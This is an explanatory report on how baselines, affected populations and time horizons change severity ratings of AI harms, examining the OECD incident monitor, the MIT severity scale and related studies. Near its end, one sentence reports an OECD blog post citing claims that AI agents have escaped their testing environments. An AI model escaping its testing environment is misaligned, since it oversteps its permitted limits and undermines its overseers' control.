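# Choosing baselines for judging the severity of AI harms

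## What a severity rating measures, and the three choices inside it

A severity rating is a score or category for how bad a harm is, not how likely it is. Governments, AI companies and the maintainers of incident databases rate AI harms this way, and use the ratings to decide which events a company must report and which models need stronger safeguards. The size of a harm depends on what it is compared with, a problem insurers and disaster statisticians faced in measuring losses long before AI.

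The *baseline* is the state of affairs with which a rater compares an outcome to judge how much harm was done. The rater also chooses the *affected population*, which is the set of people or organisations whose losses count, and the *time horizon*, which is the period over which those losses are counted. Raters who agree on every fact of a case can still disagree about its severity if they make one of these choices differently.

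### Severity, likelihood and risk

ISO/IEC Guide 51, the basis for many international product-safety standards, defines risk as the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) applies that definition to AI, and the European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply the probability of each possible harm by its severity and add up the products, which gives the *expected risk*. For example, if there is a 30% chance of losing 1,000 units and a 70% chance of losing nothing, the expected loss is 300 units.

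Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, object that a catastrophic but very improbable harm can count as a minimal risk under this multiplication. They read the Act as calling for the regulator to sort systems by severity first, then estimate probabilities only for those above some threshold. If that reading is right, rating a harm's severity too low can remove a system from consideration before anyone estimates how likely the harm is.

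The two halves are also less separate than the definition suggests. Gasiola and colleagues point out that a single interaction with an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm, but the chance that some interaction causes harm during the year is much higher, because it accumulates over people and time. Population and time horizon therefore affect the probability as well as the severity, and a careless rater may count them twice.

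A severity rating also requires a choice of unit. Deaths and money are easy units to use, and courts sometimes put a price on less tangible losses. For example, an EU court ordered the European Commission to pay €400 to a person whose data it had unlawfully transferred to a third country. But Gasiola and colleagues consider money unsuited to measuring harms to free expression or the rule of law. For these they favour an *ordinal scale*, whose levels have an order but no fixed distance between them. A level-4 harm on such a scale is worse than a level-2 harm, but we can't infer from the ratings whether it is twice as bad or how many level-2 harms would equal it.

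*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, used a scale of this kind, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), with separate definitions for ten areas of harm. Its stated scenario was "business as usual", in which organisations and governments continue their existing practices and add no new AI-specific mitigations. Its choice of population was implicit in the scale. None of the ten areas covered harm to AI systems themselves, so experts were told to adapt the column for human and civil rights when rating risks to the welfare of AI systems. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) makes the broader criticism that the severity scales in AI safety benchmarks lack principled grounding.

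### Worse off than what?

Philosophers have argued about the baseline for decades, mostly using cases with one victim and one culprit. The most popular view is the *counterfactual comparative account*, on which an event harms a person if she would have been better off had it not happened. Its baseline, a *counterfactual baseline*, is what would have happened without the event or, for AI, without the system or model the rater is judging. One rival is the historical account, on which an event harms a person if it leaves her worse off than she was before.

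The historical account is practical to apply because the past is on record, so nobody has to guess what might have been. Immerman, in *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account*, tests it with a patient whose disease is steadily worsening and whose doctor slows the decline but does not stop it. The patient is worse off after the treatment than before, even though the treatment helped. Medical researchers avoid this problem by comparing treated patients with untreated patients who have the same disease.

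A defender of the historical account can answer that the disease, not the treatment, caused the decline. Zhou (2024), in *What it means for an event to harm*, defends a version of the account on which an event harms a person if and only if it *causes* her to be worse off than before. Immerman has a second case against such versions, in which a bystander pushes a pedestrian out of the path of a car and the pedestrian skins a knee. The push caused the pedestrian to be worse off than before, but all things considered it was a rescue. Some of this disagreement is about what the two sides want to measure. Zhou is defining harm in some respect, and the pedestrian's knee is worse off, whereas Immerman wants an overall verdict. A rating of AI harms could aim at either, but a list that mixed them would be hard to read.

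Harm can also be defined without a comparison. *A Hybrid Account of Harm* (Unruh) contrasts comparative accounts with a non-comparative one. Philosophers who hold non-comparative accounts count states such as pain, disease or death as harms in themselves. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) gives the counterexample of a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings. The thief has surely harmed the winner, although owning half a jackpot is hardly a bad state.

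The counterfactual account also has problems. Adam Wingårdh argues in *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026) that in most ordinary cases it is neither true nor false that the victim would have been better off without the harmful event. This objection is probably more serious for severity ratings of single cases than for ratings of totals. An epidemiologist can have good evidence that twenty more patients died than expected without being able to tell which deaths were the extra ones.

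### Harm as a formula

Richens and colleagues turned the counterfactual account into mathematics so that an automated system could take harm into account when choosing what to do. Their definition needs a causal model of the situation, a measure of how well off the affected person is in each outcome (her *utility*), and a *default action* to serve as the baseline. Given what the agent did and what happened next, one works out what would have happened under the default action. If the person would have been better off, the harm is the size of the gap; otherwise it is zero. Where the default action could have led to several outcomes, one weights each gap by its probability and adds them up. In short, harm is the expected value of

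max(0, utility under the default action − actual utility).

The zero keeps losses separate from gains. Richens and colleagues imagine a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Of 100 patients, treatment 1 cures 60 and has no effect on the other 40, of whom the disease kills 20. Treatment 2 cures 80 and kills 20. Either way, 20 people die instead of the 50 who would have died untreated, so both treatments save a net 30 lives. But treatment 1 kills nobody, while 10 of the 20 people treatment 2 kills would have recovered on their own. Per 100 patients, treatment 2 therefore has a benefit of 40 lives saved and a harm of 10 deaths. The net difference is always benefit minus harm, so treatments with the same net difference can do different amounts of harm.

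The formula does not specify the default action, so the rater has to choose one. When a patient dies without treatment, the natural baseline depends on who failed to act. If a doctor withheld treatment that clinical guidelines required, the natural baseline is giving the treatment, and the doctor did harm. If a passing stranger with no duty of care did nothing, the natural baseline is doing nothing, and by that comparison the stranger only failed to help. Richens and colleagues hold that questions such as "was this harmful?" have no general answer until someone specifies the comparison. The philosopher Alastair Norcross goes further and denies that there are fundamental facts about which acts harm; *Some acts really harm* defends the standard account against him. A rater need not settle that dispute, but has good reason to record the baseline.

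### Preemption

The best-known objection to the counterfactual account, called the *preemption problem*, concerns harms that would have happened anyway. In a case that Immerman takes from earlier writers, a man in a rage chokes a philosopher. If he had not used techniques he learned in anger management, he would have dismembered the philosopher instead. The philosopher would have been worse off without the choking, so by simple comparison the choking did no harm. The problem arises whenever one bad event prevents another that is as bad or worse, and in particular whenever someone else was ready to do the same damage.

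Richens and colleagues give a simpler version. Alice steals Bob's golf clubs, but if she hadn't, Eve would have stolen them a moment later. Bob loses his clubs either way, so a plain comparison puts Alice's harm at zero, and since Eve in fact did nothing, it attributes the loss to no one. Richens and colleagues fix this by restricting the comparison to certain causal paths. They ask what would have happened if Alice had not stolen the clubs and Eve had still done nothing. Bob would have kept his clubs, so Alice's *direct* harm is their loss.

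This gives the right answer about the theft, but not in every case. Suppose that Eve is about to torture Bob to death, and Alice, who can't reach them, shoots Bob so that he dies without pain. The causal structure is the same as when a small theft prevents a larger one, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and that the shooter, on balance, did not. Getting both answers requires blocking the causal path through Eve in the theft and leaving it open in the shooting. Richens and colleagues accept that direct and total harm are different quantities and that the person asking has to choose between them.

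Immerman argues that the baseline itself is at fault. Dismemberment is not a neutral point of comparison, and something can be much better than dismemberment and still be very bad. Immerman thinks a good baseline replaces the event in question with a neutral one, and proposes comparing the victim's condition with what it would have been if the agent had done nothing to him.

The right comparison for a severity rating depends on the rating's purpose. Estimating how many people would be spared if a product disappeared requires the total comparison, which includes replacements, while assigning responsibility requires the direct one. AI companies face preemption in practice when they compare a new model with rival models that would give the same dangerous help.

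### Severity as a sum

Most ratings of AI harm concern many people at once, so the comparison has to run over a population. Let L stand for a person's loss in a given period, in whatever unit the rater has chosen. The severity of a harm is then

S(P, T, B) = sum, over every person in P and every period up to T, of [L with the AI − L under baseline B].

P is the affected population, T the time horizon and B the baseline. When L counts deaths and B is the number of deaths expected without the AI, S is the number of *excess deaths*, or observed deaths minus expected deaths. A rater who subtracts no baseline gets the gross count. Unlike harm as Richens and colleagues define it, S is a net figure, in which a life saved cancels a life lost.

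The same subtraction separates *absolute risk*, the total risk that a system poses, from *marginal risk*, the risk that it adds to a stated baseline. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) lists several possible baselines for an advanced AI model: human performance on the same task, the world at some earlier date, the company's own previous model, or a competitor's model. A *fixed-year baseline* is the set of tools available in a named past year, and a *current-models baseline* is the set available now, including rival AI models. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* calls these "pre-AI" and "post-AI" baselines and reports that AI developers do not consistently specify which one they use.

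Adding up losses across people is contestable. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) points out that if a moderate headache counts for anything, plain addition implies that enough headaches outweigh a premature death, which many people reject. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (2022) also argues that a probability-weighted sum of individual harms is not always appropriate. Counting only deaths avoids the headache problem, but a plain sum still treats forty deaths in one small group as equal to forty scattered among millions, though the first may be worse.

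### Three invented cases

The following cases are invented, and the numbers are round so that the arithmetic is easy to check.

- **A** is a single accident involving an AI system. It kills 40 of the 100 people exposed to it, none of whom would otherwise have died in the next five years.
- **B** is a medical tool that hospitals use on a million new patients a year. Each year 300 of them die, spread evenly over the months, and 280 would have died without the tool.
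- **C** is a consumer product with 10 million users. It causes 5 extra deaths a month for five years, and the gross count for C includes only these.

| Measure | A | B | C | Worst to least bad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gross deaths, first month | 40 | 300 ÷ 12 = 25 | 5 | A, B, C |
| Gross deaths, one year | 40 | 300 | 5 × 12 = 60 | B, C, A |
| Excess deaths, one year | 40 − 0 = 40 | 300 − 280 = 20 | 60 − 0 = 60 | C, A, B |
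| Excess deaths, five years | 40 | 20 × 5 = 100 | 60 × 5 = 300 | C, B, A |
| Excess deaths in one year, per 100,000 people exposed | 40 ÷ 100 × 100,000 = 40,000 | 20 ÷ 1,000,000 × 100,000 = 2 | 60 ÷ 10,000,000 × 100,000 = 0.6 | A, B, C |

Each case ranks first on at least one line and last on at least one other. Extending the gross count from a month to a year moves A from first to last. Subtracting the deaths that would have happened anyway does the same to B. The order by excess deaths depends on when the counting stops. C's excess deaths equal A's after eight months, and B's equal A's after two years.

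The table holds the affected population fixed, but changing it can affect the ranking just as much. Suppose A and B happen entirely within one country, a tenth of C's users live there, and the regulator counts only residents. If C's deaths are spread in proportion to its users, its excess falls from 60 deaths a year to 6, and it drops from first to last on the third line.

The gross figures also depend on an unstated choice about which deaths to count. B's count includes every death among its patients, while C's includes only the deaths that the product caused. If a rater counted deaths from any cause among C's 10 million users, the total would be tens of thousands a year, and C would rank first on the gross list by a wide margin.

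The last line of the table divides by *exposure*, the number of opportunities for harm. Santoro (2026), in *The Denominator Problem in AI Governance*, argues that a count of harms can't be interpreted without this denominator, because a doubling of reported harms may mean only that twice as many people use the product. For a tool like B, he finds several possible denominators: every output the system generates, every clinical decision it informs, or every patient encounter in which it is running. Each gives a different rate for the same deaths. Even a rate per person depends on whether the patients change from year to year. Over five years, B has 100 excess deaths among 5 million patients, or 2 per 100,000, while C has 300 among the same 10 million users, or 3 per 100,000, so C overtakes B. If B's hospitals had treated the same million patients throughout, its rate would be 10 per 100,000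 and B would stay ahead.

Rates and totals measure different things. For a single user, C is by far the safest of the three, with a risk of 0.6 in 100,000 a year, but at least one of the 10 million users will almost certainly die of it within the year. C is a *standing condition*, meaning a continuing harm that is small for each person and spread over many, with no single event to report. A is easy to notice, and B's deaths appear in hospital records, but C's may go unnoticed unless someone compares death rates.

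B's 20 excess deaths are a net figure, so the tool might have killed 20 patients and saved none, or killed 120 who would have lived and saved 100 who would have died. In the second case, the definition by Richens and colleagues puts B's harm at 120 deaths a year, which moves B from last place to first on the one-year list.

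## The OECD incident monitor: rating harm from news reports

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, runs a public database called the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. Every day, software adds events from the news, and language models classify which ones are harms, rate their severity and identify the groups affected. The OECD has also published definitions of the categories of harm and a standard form for reporting harms. The monitor rates each event from a few days of press coverage, even though the definitions include harms that build up slowly or last for years.

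### The definitions

*Defining AI incidents and related terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an *AI incident* as an event, circumstance or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. It lists four kinds of harm: injury to people's health; disruption of critical infrastructure; violations of human rights or of laws protecting fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights; and harm to property, communities or the environment. An *AI hazard* is an event that could plausibly lead to such harm but has not yet done so. The paper also defines three terms for more serious cases.

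| Level | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Hazard | An incident could plausibly follow |
| Serious hazard | A serious incident or a disaster could plausibly follow |
| Incident | Harm of one of the four kinds has occurred |
| Serious incident | Someone has died, or the harm to health, rights, property, communities or the environment is serious, or the disruption of infrastructure is serious and irreversible |
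| Disaster | A serious incident disrupts a community or society and may strain or exceed what it can cope with from its own resources |

The four kinds of harm are broad. Health includes mental health, and violations of rights include hate speech, disinformation and damage to a person's reputation. Harm to property includes financial loss and damage to an organisation's reputation. Misuse, deliberate or not, counts as use, and a near miss counts as a hazard.

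Perset and Aranda present the levels as a classification by severity, but they do not form a single scale from mild to grave. The distinction between a hazard and an incident depends on whether the harm has happened, regardless of how severe it is. For example, a fault that almost derailed a passenger train is a serious hazard, while a minor breach of copyright is an incident, and the definitions do not specify which ranks higher.

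For harms that have happened, each severity level covers a wide range. One death is enough to make an event a serious incident, and an event that kills three hundred people may get the same rating. The invented cases A, B and C would all be serious incidents, so the definitions would not rank them unless one was also a disaster. For harms short of death, Perset and Aranda let each jurisdiction decide where "serious" begins.

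The definition of a disaster does borrow the United Nations criterion of whether a community can cope. Perset and Aranda base it on definitions from the UN's disaster-risk office and the international Red Cross and Red Crescent federation. Severity therefore depends on who is harmed, since 40 deaths could overwhelm a village but not a large city. Unlike the entry rules of some disaster databases, the definition sets no minimum number of deaths. It is also loose, because an event qualifies if it *may* test a community's capacity to cope.

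### The reporting form

A year later, Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, drew up a form that any country could use. They collected 88 candidate criteria from four sources: the OECD's scheme for classifying AI systems, its portal for product recalls, the monitor, and the AI Incident Database, a separate collection in which people review each incident before inclusion. They kept 29 criteria, of which ten appeared in at least three of the sources and the other 19 filled gaps.

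Seven criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, supporting material, information about the submitter, the AI system's relation to the incident, the type of harm and the severity. The severity options are hazard, serious hazard, incident, serious incident, disaster and "other". The form lets submitters tick more than one.

Most of the facts that would justify a severity rating are optional on the form. They include the number of people affected, the deaths and injuries, the money lost, the groups harmed and the date of the first known occurrence. A submitter can therefore report a "serious incident" without saying how many people it hurt. The submitter may also work for the company that built the system. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to want to make more of the criteria mandatory.

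The form has a field for when the harm began, but none for when it ended or for a baseline, so even a fully completed form would leave gaps. The closest it comes to measuring exposure is an optional question about how widely the system was in use, with answers ranging from a pilot project to deployment across several countries or sectors.

### A cause but no baseline

The OECD definitions require a causal link, since an AI system has to *lead to* the harm. A patient's death from cancer is not an AI incident just because the hospital uses an AI tool. But once there is a causal link, the harm counts in full, and the definitions don't require anyone to estimate and subtract the harm that would have happened without the AI system.

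The OECD's *From deepfake scams to biased AI*, a blog post introducing the form, describes a woman who gave €830,000 to swindlers after deepfake videos and AI-generated images convinced her she was in touch with the actor Brad Pitt. Under the OECD definition, the whole sum is harm to property. On a counterfactual baseline, the harm would be only the money the swindlers could not have obtained with ordinary messages and doctored photographs, which could be the whole sum or very little of it.

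The definitions don't offset benefits against harms either. Perset and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that misreads road signals and causes a collision. The collision counts as an incident even if cars of that model crash less often than human drivers.

The form contains an implicit baseline in one place. It lists "failure to act" as one of the ways an AI system can be related to an incident, which covers a system that misses something it was supposed to catch. The example is a fraud-detection system that does not flag suspicious transactions, and somebody loses money. If the bank would otherwise have had no check, that person is no worse off than without the AI system, and the loss counts as harm only by comparison with a system that works as expected. A regulator reading the completed forms would have to work out which comparison each submitter had in mind.

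### From news stories to entries

The monitor does not yet use the form. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the automated process in use since November 2024.

1. Event Registry, a news-tracking platform, processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into an "event". The monitor retrieves events with AI-related tags, such as machine learning, self-driving car or facial recognition.
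2. A small language model, OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, reads a summary of each event and discards those that seem to have nothing to do with AI harms. A larger model, GPT-4o, then sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events.
3. The models repeat the sorting on the individual articles, this time reading the text of each. If the articles disagree, the event takes the most common label among them.
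4. A third model, o3-mini, writes a title and summary and fills in the type of harm, the severity, the affected groups and the country. It works from the top three articles, which come from different outlets and rank by the standing of each outlet in its own country.
5. The software finds the ten existing entries whose summaries are most similar to the new one, and o3-mini decides whether the event belongs with any of them. If it doesn't, the event becomes a new entry.

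In December 2026 the OECD still listed these three models, which OpenAI released in 2024 and early 2025. It also gave the monitor's output both as about 10 incidents or hazards a day, out of roughly 1,000 events analysed, and as an average of 30 a day. The OECD does not reconcile these figures, which come to about 3,650 and nearly 11,000 entries a year.

The vote in the third step can change an event's level. In the OECD's example, the models first label an event an incident, but two of its three articles are classified as hazards, so the event becomes a hazard. Whether the monitor records a harm as having happened can thus depend on whether more articles cover the victims or what might happen next.

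The model o3-mini identifies the affected population only from the three articles it reads. It picks from a list of categories such as consumers, workers, women and children, so the field records the kinds of people harmed but not how many. It omits people whose losses no newspaper covered.

The time horizon is even shorter. The process runs daily on events that are one to four days old, and the monitor adds new articles to an event's entry for four days after the event. The OECD chose this window to catch the peak of press coverage, and warns that later articles are likely to be "misclassified as a separate event". But o3-mini sets the severity and the affected groups when the entry first appears, so articles added after that do not change the rating.

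The 2024 definitions allow for much longer periods. Perset and Aranda note that a serious incident can do harm over time and that small incidents can add up to a serious one, but the monitor has no step that adds them up. The word "circumstance" in the definition seems broad enough to include a standing condition, such as a product that causes a few extra deaths every month, but such a condition might never produce an event for Event Registry to detect. It would probably enter the monitor only when someone filed a lawsuit or published a study, and the entry would carry the date of the news.

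### Three million images

In early January 2026, news outlets reported that people were using Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI, to turn photographs of women and children into sexualised images. The images spread on the social network X, which includes Grok. The OECD's *Grok AI Image Editing Sparks Global Outcry Over Non-Consensual Sexualized Images* (2026), an entry dated 3 January, lists women and children as the affected groups and gives the severity as "AI incident". Its summary mentions "widespread harm" but does not give the number of images.

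The OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026), a new entry dated 23 January, puts the total at around 3 million images between 29 December and 9 January, or more than 270,000 a day. Of these, 23,000 probably depicted minors. The earlier entry's summary still gave no number in late February. The OECD's *AI Chatbot Grok Generates Sexually Abusive and Offensive Content, Prompting Public Outcry* (2026), dated 2 January, still had none in late November.

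Three million sexualised images of people who had not consented, including thousands of images of children, would count as a serious violation of human rights in most jurisdictions, and therefore as a serious incident under the 2024 definitions. But the 3 January entry is rated "AI incident", which only repeats the result of the earlier sorting step. The scale itself may be part of the reason. Perset and colleagues describe the monitor's severity field as mostly about physical harm, with values including hazard, injury and death, and such a scale cannot distinguish three images from three million.

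The OECD may since have stopped displaying severity levels. In August 2026, the 23 January entry showed none. In September, the monitor's search page let users filter by type of harm, with separate options for death and injury, but not by severity.

The affected groups also changed, from women and children in the 3 January entry to children and "other" in the 23 January entry. A researcher who filtered for harms to women would therefore miss the later entry, which contains the 3 million figure. Neither entry gives the number of victims. The 3 million figure counts images, and one person could appear in hundreds of them.

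The articles attached to the 3 January entry give some idea of how reliable the sorting is. On 6 January several Japanese outlets reported that X had warned users against making illegal content with Grok. The models labelled some of these reports as incidents and others as "Complementary Information", a category missing from the OECD's account of its method. The explanation for one "Complementary Information" label was that "There is no report of actual harm occurring yet", although the press had been reporting victims for days. The articles differed in content, so some variation is reasonable, but a few such labels could decide a closer vote. The OECD describes its sources as reputable international news outlets, yet the list for this entry includes a blog and several sites that compile internet news.

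### What a count of entries measures

At least ten entries in the OECD's monitor, dated from 2 January to 3 February 2026, concern the Grok images. *EU Criticizes and Restricts Grok AI for Generating Sexualized Images* (2026) covers official criticism and xAI's decision to limit the feature to paying users. *AI Tool Grok Blocked and Investigated for Generating Illegal and Harmful Content* (2026) covers the blocking of Grok in Malaysia and Indonesia. Two entries from 23 January cover the same 3 million images, and the second is *Grok AI Generates Millions of Harmful Deepfake Images, Triggers Global Outrage* (2026). There is a stronger case for counting the last of the ten, *Grok AI Continues to Generate Non-Consensual Sexualized Images Despite Restrictions* (2026), as a separate incident, because it concerns images that Grok made after xAI had promised to stop them.

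The AI Incident Database counts the episode as one incident, dated 25 December 2025, with 29 reports attached. The two collections' totals for this episode therefore differ tenfold, although the underlying harm is the same.

A single death can also produce several entries. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who had confided in ChatGPT, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, according to the AI Incident Database's *Chatbot users experiencing suicidal ideation*. His death appears in the monitor in August 2025, in the OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025). It appears again in April 2026, when his mother was campaigning for new laws, in the OECD's *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026). Because the dates follow the lawsuit and the campaign, a chart of entries by month would count his death twice, and not in the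 month he died.

The number of entries is therefore a better measure of press attention than of harm. The OECD itself calls the database an "automated media discourse monitor". The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* sorts the entries into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, but does not present these shares as rates of harm.

The monitor's front page also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news, even though they seem to be getting more media attention. The denominator here is AI news, whereas Santoro asks for one that counts uses of the technology. The share falls whenever AI news grows faster than reports of harm, which could happen for many reasons, such as a busy year for product launches or company results.

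### Caveats and planned changes

The OECD says that the reported events are probably only a subset of all AI incidents and hazards. It does not independently verify the articles, and it asks readers not to report the entries as its official views. It still labels the monitor a beta version. Policy writers nevertheless use the monitor as evidence. The OECD blog post *How can policymakers manage AI risks under uncertainty?* (4 December 2026) links to a monitor entry to support its statement that AI agents have escaped their testing environments. The post also argues that for many emerging AI risks nobody can yet estimate likelihood or severity with confidence.

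The OECD plans to let anyone report an incident using the 2025 form, and to supplement the news reports with court rulings and decisions by supervisory authorities. It described open submissions as under development in both September 2025 and December 2026.

Open submissions would let the monitor include people whose harms no newspaper had covered. They would also bring in severity ratings from people with a stake in the result, including victims and employees of the developer, and the form gives them no threshold for "serious". Court rulings would add evidence from months or years after an event and, in some cases, a finding about whether the AI system caused the harm. Neither would correct an entry like that of 3 January unless the OECD also began to revise severity ratings after an entry first appears.

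## The MIT severity scale and studies that re-rank the same incidents

The AI Incident Tracker, maintained by researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), uses numerical thresholds to separate many events that the OECD's definitions would rate alike. It covers 1,600 incidents from the AI Incident Database, according to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?*, and rates each from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) on every kind of harm. Three other studies rank AI harms using the tracker's ratings, an adapted version of its scale, or a rule of their own. One of them ranks the same incidents in two ways, with almost exactly opposite results.

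### How the tracker rates an incident

The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Harm Taxonomy* describes the tracker's 13 categories of harm. Ten come from a taxonomy by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET): physical harm, infrastructure, property, financial loss, the environment, toxic or malicious content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms, and privacy. MIT added psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse.

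MIT's scale takes its categories from CSET and adds severity thresholds, using criteria such as numbers of deaths and dollars. In CSET's first scheme, which the AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* documents, two people classified each incident and gave it a single overall severity. They rated 46 incidents negligible and 6 severe. CSET's *Adding structure to AI Harm*, which sets out the later framework, left severity to future versions.

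A language model assigns the severity ratings. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes the original tool, which used Anthropic's Claude Sonnet. The model first summarised the reports of an incident, listed the harms and classified the type of risk. It then rated the severity of each harm in a separate step, using only that list, because Mylius had found that commentary in the original reports contributed to wrong ratings. In spot checks, roughly 20% of incidents had a rating one or two levels away from a human's, more often in categories that depend on wording than in those that depend on numbers. The MIT AI Risk Initiative now says that the model agrees with expert consensus about as well as two experts agree with each other, but the article with the evidence has not yet been published.

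The tracker rates incidents one at a time, and the MIT AI Risk Initiative says it does not capture diffuse harms that build up over many events, such as job losses. An ongoing condition therefore gets no rating of its own.

### Deaths, dollars and rights at the same level

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the survey of 272 experts introduced earlier, used an adapted version of the scale with ten categories. It published the *anchors*, the descriptions that define each level. Three of the ten categories are enough to show how the anchors compare across categories.

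| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Human and civil rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 Negligible | At most minor injuries | Under $10,000 | At most minor inconvenience |
| 2 Minor | Moderate to severe injuries, nobody killed | $10,000 to $1 million | Significant to severe restrictions on thousands of people |
| 3 Substantial | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Major to widespread violations affecting thousands |
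| 4 Severe | Mass casualties, up to 1 million deaths | $100 million to $10 billion | Systematic violations affecting hundreds of thousands to millions |
| 5 Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Abolition of rights, or a catastrophe for them across continents |

"Casualties" can include the injured, but level 2 already covers injuries without deaths, so the 1 to 99 casualties at level 3 are presumably deaths. If so, level 3 starts at one death or $1 million and level 4 at 100 deaths or $100 million, which both equate one death with $1 million. A fraud that costs its victims $150 million therefore ranks at level 4, above an accident that kills 99 people. The implied figure falls to $10,000 a death at the top of level 4, where the limits are a million deaths and $10 billion, and is $100,000 at the bottom of level 5.

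The scale handles injuries worse, because level 2 has no upper limit on the number of people hurt. One broken leg and 5,000 severe injuries are both level 2, and so is a loss of at most $1 million, which is at most $200 for each of the 5,000 injuries. In the rights column, levels 2 and 3 both cover harm to "thousands" of people, so a rater has to tell "severe restrictions" from "major violations" by the adjectives.

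The financial column also has a gap. The tracker's catastrophic level started at $10 billion, but estimates of some existing damage, such as that from cybercrime, already exceed that every year. The survey therefore raised the floor to $100 billion but didn't extend level 4 to meet it, so a loss of $50 billion has no level.

Mylius intends the scale only for comparisons within one category and does not claim that a level means the same in different categories. Its users compare across categories anyway. MIT FutureTech, the group behind the survey, told experts to use the highest applicable level when a risk could do several kinds of harm. A preset search by the MIT AI Risk Initiative on the tracker's website also sorts incidents by their highest score in any category. Taking the highest score avoids adding a death to a privacy breach, but it still treats a 4 in one category as worse than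 a 3 in another. The problem also arises outside MIT. A stress test discussed below with the reporting laws found no way to combine categories either.

The anchors don't specify a baseline or a time period, so the levels of the invented cases can depend on which ones the rater uses. A's 40 deaths are level 3. B is level 4 if the rater counts all 300 patients who die in a year, and level 3 if the rater counts only the 20 excess deaths. C is level 3 after one year, with 60 deaths, and level 4 after five years, with 300. But if newspapers reported C's deaths one by one, the tracker could contain 300 incidents at level 3 and none at level 4.

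### Ranking harms by who suffers them

*AI Harmonics* (Vei, Giudici and colleagues, 2025) ranks categories of harm by which groups they affect. It uses 816 annotations from AIAAIC, a different public collection of AI incidents. Experts made these annotations in March and April 2024, recording the type of harm and the groups harmed.

The method requires ranking groups by how much harm to them counts. The study's ranking, from least to most, is artists and other creators (1), "subjects" (2), companies (3), investors (4), workers (5), users (6), vulnerable groups (7), government (8) and the general public (9). "Subjects" are people such as patients or immigrants whom a system targets and who have little control over it. Harm to them counts for less than harm to investors. Vei and colleagues call the order illustrative and invite users of the method to substitute their own.

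For each category of harm, they work out the share of annotations that fall on each group. They then draw a curve with the cumulative share on the horizontal axis and the group's rank, divided by nine, on the vertical axis. The area under the curve is the score, which they call AIH. The geometry reduces to a short formula:

AIH = (average rank of the harmed groups − ½) ÷ 9.

Suppose a category has ten annotations, of which five concern users, three vulnerable groups and two the general public. The average rank is (5 × 6 + 3 × 7 + 2 × 9) ÷ 10 = 6.9, and the score is (6.9 − 0.5) ÷ 9 = 0.71. If all ten annotations concerned artists, the score would be (1 − 0.5) ÷ 9 = 0.06.

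AIH measures how high the affected groups stand in the chosen order. Vei and colleagues instead describe it as a measure of how concentrated a harm is, by analogy with the Gini index of income inequality. But a harm that falls entirely on artists gets the lowest possible score, even though it is as concentrated as a harm can be, and a harm spread evenly over all nine groups scores 0.5. AIH also doesn't account for how badly anyone was hurt, so a worker's death adds less to a category's score than an afternoon lost by a member of the public.

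Human rights and civil liberties ranks first by number of incidents, with 40 affecting vulnerable groups and 39 affecting users, but ties for sixth by AIH. The table gives the study's scores, the scores if the order of the groups were reversed (one minus the original), and the lowest and highest scores that Vei and colleagues found under any order.

| Category of harm | AIH | AIH, order reversed | Range over all orders |
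|---|---|---|---|
| Political and economic | 0.85 | 0.15 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Physical | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.13–0.86 |
| Psychological | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.19–0.80 |
| Emotional and psychological | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.18–0.81 |
| Societal and cultural | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.24–0.76 |
| Human rights and civil liberties | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.21–0.78 |
| Reputational | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.23–0.76 |
| Autonomy | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.19–0.80 |
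| Financial and business | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.35–0.67 |

Political and economic harm comes first partly because the chosen order gives it a score of 0.85, just short of the 0.86 it would get under the most favourable order. Physical harm could score as high, or as low as 0.13, depending on the order.

Vei and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the ranking is robust. They swapped randomly chosen pairs of neighbouring groups, up to five times, and the new rankings of harms correlated at 0.97 or higher with one another and with the original. They also deleted up to 80% of the annotations at random, and the highest and lowest categories kept their places. The deletions are good evidence that the result doesn't depend on a few incidents. The swaps are a weak test of deep disagreement over values, because moving the general public from the top of the order to the bottom would take eight swaps,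 though ranking subjects above investors would take only two.

### Ranking harms by how the ratings cluster

*Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (Giudici, Sarabia and Vei, 2026) uses the MIT tracker's ratings of 1,498 incidents as of June 2026. In that version, each incident has 30 ratings, three in each of ten categories, for a total of 44,940. The *direct* rating covers harm that the incident itself did, the *indirect* rating covers secondary harm, and the *inferred* rating covers further harm that the incident's description suggests.

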